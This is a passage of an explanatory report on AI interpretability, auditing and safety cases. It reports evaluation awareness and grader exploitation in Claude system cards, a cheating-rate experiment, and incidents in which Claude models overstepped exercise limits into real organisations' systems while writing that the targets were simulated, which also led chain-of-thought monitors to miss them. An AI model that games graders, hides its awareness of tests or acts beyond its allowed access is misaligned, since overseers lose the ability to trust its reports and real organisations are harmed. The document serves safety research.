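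NLAs also helped in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The data itself was the conclusive evidence, and anyone with access could read it. Engineers could likewise use an NLA to find leads on an unexplained failure, such as a refund agent that approves strange claims.

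The researchers also tried NLAs on an auditing benchmark. AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to be misaligned, and had to find the root cause of the misalignment. Agents with an NLA did better than those without one, and some succeeded without seeing the training data that had caused the misalignment, which agents in earlier work had needed.

In the benchmark, as in the red-team exercise with a planted fault, there was definitely something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, and a tool that invents details could lead investigators to search for a hidden objective that does not exist. An auditor would therefore also want to know how often agents with an NLA raise false alarms about harmless models.

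### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, with each major release. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so in 29% of test transcripts. The card also covers Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from this audit in which the model's activations contained unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score it.

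According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's written reasoning in about 0.1% of training episodes included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. A tool that describes activations in words found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the episodes that Anthropic sampled, but this figure includes harmless cases, since a model can register that its work will be graded and still do it honestly. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 0.5% of episodes in which the activations suggested that the model was adapting its work to exploit the grader. That is five times the written rate, but Anthropic cautions that the 0.5% depends on how the researchers prompted the tool and includes some cases the company considers benign.

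Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. The model became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, deceive without prompting, leave out important information and give reasoning that did not match its answer. Anthropic saw no broader rise in misaligned behaviour, and interpreted the results to mean that evaluation awareness may make the model slightly more honest and thorough.

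The controls make this result hard to interpret. One of the control directions, which were supposed to be meaningless, reduced the model's remarks about being in a test about as much as the real directions did. The drop in remarks is therefore poor evidence that the researchers removed evaluation awareness in particular, and general interference with the model may also have caused some of the changes in behaviour.

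An outside critique of the card praises its candour but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods justify. If Opus 4.8 is more honest when it recognises a test, its good test results depend partly on that recognition, and it may be somewhat less honest with customers. Finding no broader change is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have detected one.

The critique also questions Anthropic's inference that Opus 4.8 would struggle to hide anything in its chain of thought on purpose. Anthropic bases this on the fact that the model is bad at following instructions about what to include there. Even if the inference is right, reasoning can be missing from the text without any attempt to hide it, as the figures on grader awareness suggest.

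Another objection is that the models used in Anthropic's automated audit were themselves versions of Claude. The audit ran about 2,600 sessions in which one model probed Opus 4.8 and another scored the results. If these models share a blind spot with Opus 4.8, their agreement adds little evidence. AISI and the testing company Andon Labs also ran their own tests, so the assessment did not rest entirely on Claude's judgement, but AISI's version of the audit covered fewer scenarios. None of these objections shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and the critique does not claim that they do.

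### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card:

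| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because they count only awareness linked to a choice and include awareness that the model stated openly. A judge also inferred that link from the evidence, which is weaker support than an experiment that removes the awareness and checks whether the choice changes.

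Even if the transcripts in the 43% were worthless as evidence about real use, 3,000 clean trials would still count as 1,710, and the upper bound would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The percentage alone is therefore not alarming. Which tests the model recognised, and how differently it behaved in them, matter more. cheema mainly complains that the card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

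*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment suggesting that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. The experiment used a programming task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single environment, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing.

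This experiment needed no access to the model's activations, so anyone who can write a prompt can run one like it. Internals evidence could help with the interpretation, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. Let a be the share of those runs, c₁ the cheating rate when the model recognises a test, and c₀ the rate when it does not. The observed rate is then

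a · c₁ + (1 − a) · c₀

With c₁ taken as 7%, an observed rate of 34% means that c₀ is 34% if the model never suspected a test, and 61% if it suspected one in half of the runs. A shop that wants to know how the model behaves with real customers needs c₀, so it needs an estimate of a, the share of runs in which the model suspected a test. An NLA could help with that estimate, though any errors in its readings would carry over into c₀.

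peralice also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did cheat. This was only one task, but it fits the idea that the model has become better at avoiding recognisable traps than at avoiding cheating in general.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

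In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents and seven runs. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's system. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic used several methods to find out why the models acted as they did, so the report shows how much evidence from inside the models contributed to a real investigation.

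Anthropic initially said, on 30 July, that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think everything they reached was part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote.

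Much of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind was behavioural. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier transcript, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers edited what the model had just seen at chosen points in the transcript and restarted it from there. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its harmful plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, and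 in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Evidence from the model's internals supported the same conclusion but was much weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA texts contained a signal that the surroundings were real, a possibility that did not appear in the nearby written reasoning. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences.

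The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA outputs "real" when a model is in an actual simulation. The models were also reading pages from real websites, so an activation could represent "this is a real company's page" while the model still based its later choices on the assumption that everything was simulated. Anthropic describes the results as inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state.

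Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was rationalising, or constructing excuses to continue. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, NLAs showed a stable signal of rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so an NLA text such as "building a justification" might just describe the answer.

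A comparison group would help to rule this out, and Anthropic tried one with an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. In 225 answers, this model indicated that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of them it continued the task anyway. Ten of the 210 contained a stable signal of rationalising. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If the comparison group was only the remaining 15 answers, this result is not very informative, because even at the same rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no signal about half the time.

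The investigation of Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much researchers can learn without looking inside a model. The model had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When Anthropic added evidence that the company was real, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had treated the attack as authorised, so stating the limits of the exercise explicitly would probably have helped more than making it obvious that the target was real.

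In its overall assessment, Anthropic most trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But when Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including live monitors that can block an action, would have caught it. Anthropic also believes that cutting the exercises off from the internet as intended, a control that works regardless of the model's reasoning, would have prevented all four incidents.

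Evaluation awareness may make a model behave better in tests than in real use. In the incidents, however, Mythos 5 did harm in the real world while writing that it was in a test. Suppressing a model's representation of "this is a test" could therefore make it more dangerous in one situation and safer in another.

For the same reason, Anthropic is cautious about its attempts to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of these runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The runs do not establish what these models would do if they mistakenly said the same about the real internet.

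In a separate incident during AISI's own tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for these tests, which was its standard practice at the time.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

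### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and explaining how these work together. This research produced sparse autoencoders, which split activations into large numbers of simpler features. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

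One reason to look inside the model is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI attributes this to Astra writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company did not intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

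If a model can solve problems silently, a monitor reading its chain of thought may miss steps that a less capable model would have had to write down. This ability does not prove that the model is hiding anything.

The incidents were another reason, because investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation drove its decisions. Lindsey rightly considers these natural questions for interpretability. But in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases, editing the transcript and rerunning the model showed what drove its decisions more clearly than the internal tools showed what it was "thinking". The case for investing in those tools rests largely on the expectation that behavioural methods will get worse as models write down less of their reasoning.

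Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues described a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Their motivating example was the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers needed only a direction they could find, suppress and compare with controls, without a complete account of how the model worked.

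## Checking interpretability findings and using them in proofs

Suppose the supplier's researcher reports that an internal feature of the refund agent, labelled "customer is angry" by the researcher, makes the agent pay doubtful claims. The shop cannot see the feature, and the label is only the researcher's interpretation. Ordinary checks would help the shop decide whether to believe the report. Mathematical proof can provide a stricter check. Interpretability can also help with proofs, because someone who understands how a network computes its answers can sometimes prove something about it with far less calculation.

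### Five checks on a finding

The researcher should write down a specific prediction before running the test, such as that turning up the anger feature will make the agent pay at least 60 of 200 refused claims. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, whereas "anger matters" fits almost any result. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends measuring progress on similar tasks, such as predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour.

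Turning the feature up also gives better evidence than a correlation, because it is an intervention. The feature could be active whenever customers are angry and still have no effect on payments. The researcher should also turn the feature down in claims that the agent pays, and repeat both runs with unrelated features as controls. However, removing parts of a network one at a time can mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example in which two parts cancel each other out. Removing either one ruins the output, so each looks essential, but removing both changes nothing.

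Comparison with a simple baseline shows whether the internal analysis added anything. If counting exclamation marks predicts the doubtful payments as well as the feature does, the shop can use the count instead. Google DeepMind's team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and tries complex ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

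Baselines can also show that a measure is bad. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a study that scored how well automatically written labels fitted the features of language models. The labels scored about as well for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as for trained ones.

The fourth check is whether repeated runs and different methods agree. Ladner and Althoff cite another study in which researchers applied the same feature-finding method twice to the same model and data and got different features. The shop should check whether "customer is angry" appears again in a second run, and whether an unrelated method, such as rewriting the messages in a calmer tone, leads to the same conclusion. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a flaw.

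Finally, the researcher should test the method on models with planted flaws. Someone else could train 20 copies of the refund agent, ten of them to favour angry customers, and have the researcher examine all 20 without knowing which are which. Suppose the method flags eight of the flawed copies and three of the sound ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that an agent has the flaw by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the shop had put the chance of the flaw at 10%, it should raise this to 23% after a flag and lower it to 3% after a clean result.

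Nobody could calculate either number without the sound copies. The estimates are still rough, because eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. A flaw trained into a model on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to approximate part of the model. When they report that a model contains a feature for anger or the Golden Gate Bridge, they have often found that feature in the second network.

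The sparse autoencoder is the best-known kind. At each layer, GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token as a list h of 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list f, with 24,576 features in the version that Ladner and Althoff tested, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The function φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ close to h. It also penalises active features, so that only a few of the 24,576 are above zero for any token. Researchers usually label a feature by giving another language model the passages that activate that feature and asking for a short description.

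A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of one part of the language model from that part's input. That part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons in each layer that transforms each token's numbers separately after an attention step has moved information between tokens. In the refund agent, an autoencoder might show that the information "customer is angry" is present at some point, while a transcoder might show a step that turns that information into "approve".

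Both are approximations. If the stand-in's output differs from the original's, its features may describe a computation that the model does not perform.

### Rewording the input

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. They used small open-weight models from five families, with 124 million to 2.6 billion weights, and reworded the inputs in three ways. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym from a standard dictionary database. The next replaced every content word before the word under study, and the strongest had a language model paraphrase the sentence.

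They then compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If the lists share s features, the index is s/(40 − s), so sharing 10 gives 0.33. The table shows the overlap in each stand-in's worst layer.

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
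|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
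| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, 0.27 means that only eight or nine of the top 20 features stayed in the top 20 after one synonym swap, and 0.05 means that about two did after a paraphrase. The true worst-case figures can be no higher than these and may be lower, because a more thorough search might find a rewording that replaces more of the features.

Ladner and Althoff's statement that almost all dominant features change applies mainly to GPT-2's autoencoder, which kept the fewest of its top 20 features after a paraphrase. The other stand-ins kept roughly 4 to 11. GPT-2's transcoder kept the most, so the choice of stand-in matters a great deal even for the same model. Neither type is reliably better, since the autoencoder kept more features than the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B.

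Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request for help to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" concerned biology, including mould growth and cell processes. After the attack, none of those four was in the top eight, so an auditor relying on the features might have allowed the request.

The example is less realistic than it first appears. It changes "someone" to "somebody", but the features listed after the attack come from an activation found by a search program, not from the reworded sentence. The program looked for the most damaging activation in a region around those that such synonyms produce. Such a region also contains activations that no actual sentence produces. The result shows that the features are fragile, but it does not identify a sentence that an attacker could type to change them.

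### Proving how far a stand-in can be wrong

Because failed attacks cannot show that a stand-in is good, Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on the gap between stand-in and model. For an autoencoder, they looked for a number δ such that

‖h − ĥ‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a region H

which means that none of the 768 numbers is ever wrong by more than δ. For a transcoder, the gap is the difference between its output and the MLP's. The region H is a box, with a range for each number, that covers the activations from many rewordings of one sentence.

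Suppose h is a single number between 1 and 2, and the autoencoder always returns 0.9h. The error is 0.1h, which is at most 0.2, so δ = 0.2 holds for all of the infinitely many values of h, and no one has to test each one.

In a real network, the verifier subtracts the stand-in's output from the original's and calculates the range of possible differences. Sums and multiplications by fixed weights are easy to handle. The function φ bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line plus an error range wide enough to contain the true curve. The calculated range can therefore be too wide but never too narrow. The verifier tries different values of δ to find the smallest error bound it can prove. Attacks supply a lower limit on the worst error, so its true value lies between that limit and the proven bound.

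At layer 1, GPT-2's autoencoder had a proven δ of just under 1. Rewording a sentence changes GPT-2's own activations by similar amounts, so this error is not negligible. δ grew in later layers, until Ladner and Althoff considered that the features arguably no longer supported meaningful interpretation. The errors found by attacks grew too, so loose proofs do not explain the growth.

They then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder, using the calculated error range as a penalty. The proven bound became about 90% tighter, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9.

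Even so, only two or three of the retrained autoencoder's top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. To prove that a feature stays there, the verifier must show that fewer than 20 others could reach that feature's lowest possible value. More features may stay in practice. The autoencoder also averages fewer than 14 active features, so a top-20 list will usually include some inactive ones.

The low number may also reflect instability in the model itself. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-synonym changes. When a model's computation changes, the features of a faithful stand-in should change too, so some of the instability in the table may accurately describe the models. Judging the stand-ins on the other 79% of changes would be fairer, although a model can also reach the same prediction through a different computation.

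These proofs cover one layer at a time. Chaining them into a proof about the whole model would require each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but at layer 6 the regions were about five times too small. The proofs also do not show whether the features' labels are correct. An autoencoder could reproduce every activation almost perfectly while the feature labelled "customer is angry" responded to capital letters. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a stand-in with too few features may have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

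Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations in the rest of the network and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a region. In experiments on image-recognition networks, their method found circuits with much stronger guarantees than circuits chosen by sampling, which stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the image.

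### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Besides being something a proof can check, an explanation can reduce the computation a proof needs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very small network similar to a language model. (Jason Gross, who led the project, is not the Gross who verified the sepsis policy.) The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies' average accuracy was 99.92%.

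The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64.

Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about e^1.236, or 3.4, so a number that is 5 larger gets nearly 500 times as much. The order of the list has little effect.

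A proof that needs less computation uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the list 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. Simpler lists, such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value from the original. The researchers prove that if the network is right on all of these simpler lists, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers. Because order hardly matters, it can also assume the worst order for each combination without weakening the guarantee much.

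Some proofs use even less computation by considering only two numbers at a time and assuming the worst about everything else, which can make their bounds far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10, because it lets y be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of a shared variable into one part before taking the worst cases.

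| Proof | Approximate calculations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The three-number proof takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every list, but it can only show that the error rate is at most 4.7%, when the true rate is 0.08%. Most of this gap comes from parts of the computation that the explanation does not cover. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the unexplained parts with zeros or average values. A proof in effect replaces them with the worst values they could take, so it is a much stricter test.

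One proof method approximated the network's attention pattern with a single simple rule. It required the same amount of computation for every copy of the network, but gave better bounds for the copies that followed the rule more closely. Gross and colleagues conclude that the bound can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) generalises the idea. A verifier program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation should give a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter calculation or both. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 40), Jason Gross discusses using such proofs to benchmark interpretability research.

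### Why the proofs have stayed small

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how they accumulate from layer to layer. If layer l can magnify an existing error by a factor of at most K and adds a new error of at most e, the total error satisfies

ε(l) ≤ K · ε(l − 1) + e

If each layer can double the error it receives (K = 2) and add up to 0.1 of its own (e = 0.1), the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. In practice the errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof must include a reason why they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem even within one layer. When they approximated three matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason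 why such errors stay small.

Researchers also had to write each early proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, which resembles an autoencoder but uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. In a test on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the recipe gave useful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

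The proof works best when one feature dominates each neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty that encourages this. In the middle layer they examined, keeping only each neuron's strongest feature preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full crosscoder, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty. They also summarise a study by Wu and colleagues of networks trained on an abstract algebra problem, in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

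Another approach is to give up guarantees about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that funded the 2024 project, also wants to use an understanding of a network to verify that it will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it is looking for mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones. Gross and colleagues suggest guarantees about typical behaviour, which would assume that unexplained errors combine as random noise would. Such a guarantee could help estimate how often an agent fails by accident. It would be much less useful against a fraudster, who searches for the rare input on which the errors reinforce each other.

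These results are far from a proof about a refund agent's judgement. The network in the 2024 study does one arithmetic task with a single right answer. Even so, the accuracy that the shorter proofs could guarantee was about 5 percentage points below the network's actual accuracy at best, and close to zero at worst.

### Simple policies are faster to verify

A developer can avoid some of this work by choosing a simpler policy at the start. For *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger neural networks on control tasks and video games. They measured each policy's simplicity by the time it took to choose an action and the memory it occupied when written as plain code.

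For the neural-network policies, they then timed a verifier on 500 randomly generated questions per task. In a moon-landing game, a question might be whether, when the craft is near the ground, the policy ever fires the engine that pushes it down. They counted only the questions where the verifier proved that the action could never happen. Verification time rose steeply as the policies became larger and slower, consistent with the exponential worst case for such verifiers.

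The simpler policies in the experiment were also smaller, and a smaller network gives the verifier less to search, so the experiment does not show that understanding a policy speeds up its verification. Gross and colleagues provide better evidence for that claim because they reduced the computation the proof needed without changing the network. Kohler and colleagues also left decision trees out of the timing comparison because verifying them requires different software.

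In the moon-landing game, policies could be made simpler up to a point without scoring worse. But none of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe. A small policy could not read customers' letters either, but the shop could still use one to handle unopened goods returned within 30 days and verify that part directly.

### Can researchers rule out deception?

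Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once hoped that researchers would understand neural networks completely. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he says that this vision is probably dead and that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. His team turned to more practical goals in 2025.

Nanda argues that researchers can show a model is dangerous by finding a mechanism that makes it deceive people and using interventions to confirm what the mechanism does. If they find no such mechanism, one may still exist in a part of the network that their tools do not explain. He asks how much of a model they would have to understand to rule deception out, and whether even 99% would be enough. Current tools miss some features and mislabel others, networks seem to contain many messy special-case rules, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways that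 the tools cannot read.

In the trial with planted flaws, which had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a clean result lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 3%. If the real flaw is harder to find than the planted ones and the test detects it only 30% of the time, a clean result is just as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, so the chance stays at 10%.

Nanda wants developers to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, and thinks it is more useful for showing misalignment than for ruling it out. He does not recommend relying on behavioural tests instead, because he thinks their problems are equally serious.

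Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and complete understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works. Researchers who see only that suppressing a direction improves behaviour may have no idea when it will stop working.

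Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, but he sees this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a somewhat stricter test. However, the team explained new models it had trained to have few connections, so the comparison with explaining an ordinary model is not exact.

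A critic replying to Gao's essay doubts that complete understanding of a model is possible even in principle, because the model's knowledge is as detailed as the world it has learned about, and no person could hold all of it. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network changes the answer. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts also sometimes compensate, which can make an important part look unimportant.

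The work on compact proofs supports the critic's view that certainty is difficult to reach. Gross and colleagues had a good explanation of a one-layer network that did one simple task, but the proofs based on it that needed little computation still left much of the network's accuracy unproven. A defender could reply that researchers don't need to explain every part of a model if they can build a new one from the parts they understand and discard the rest. This would remove any mechanism hidden in the discarded parts, but the new model would have to work well enough to be worth using, and parts that are harmless separately could still do harm in combination.

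Gao does not claim that anyone can do this for a current model. His nearest milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

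## Combining the three in one safety argument

Nobody can yet interpret a large model well enough to certify it, so whoever approves an agent has to rely on several kinds of partial evidence. Engineers in older industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted it.

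### How a safety case is built

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names four components of a safety case: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope in which the case holds. The writer of a safety case starts with one claim about a stated use and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one.

People who write safety cases tend to skip the arguments that connect evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, which leaves the reader to guess why that evidence would have revealed the risk if it existed. For a model check, the missing argument would explain why we should think the formal model matches the running software.

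*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument: the AI system cannot do the harm, outside controls would stop it, it could do the harm but will not, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument for the refund agent's identity rule is of the second kind, because the guard blocks the payment. The argument for its entitlement rule is that the agent could break the rule but will not, which is much harder to support.

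A safety case also lists doubts about its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. The template in *Institutional Red-Teaming* includes them alongside the hazard, claims, evidence and monitoring duties. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends a register of unknowns and proposes measuring how quickly an organisation stops relying on old evidence after the agent changes.

### A short case for the refund agent

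Suppose the shop wants to claim that, over the next year, the agent can pay refunds of up to £200 in the chat window without human approval, and wrong refunds will cost less than £15,000. The claim applies only to a fixed model version and a fixed set of instructions, tools and guard. The shop expects 100,000 conversations and 10,000 refunds averaging £40. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
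|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no refund before the identity check has succeeded for the order's owner | A model check of the guard and a proof about its running code | A thief may know enough about Ana to pass the check, or a payment route may bypass the guard |
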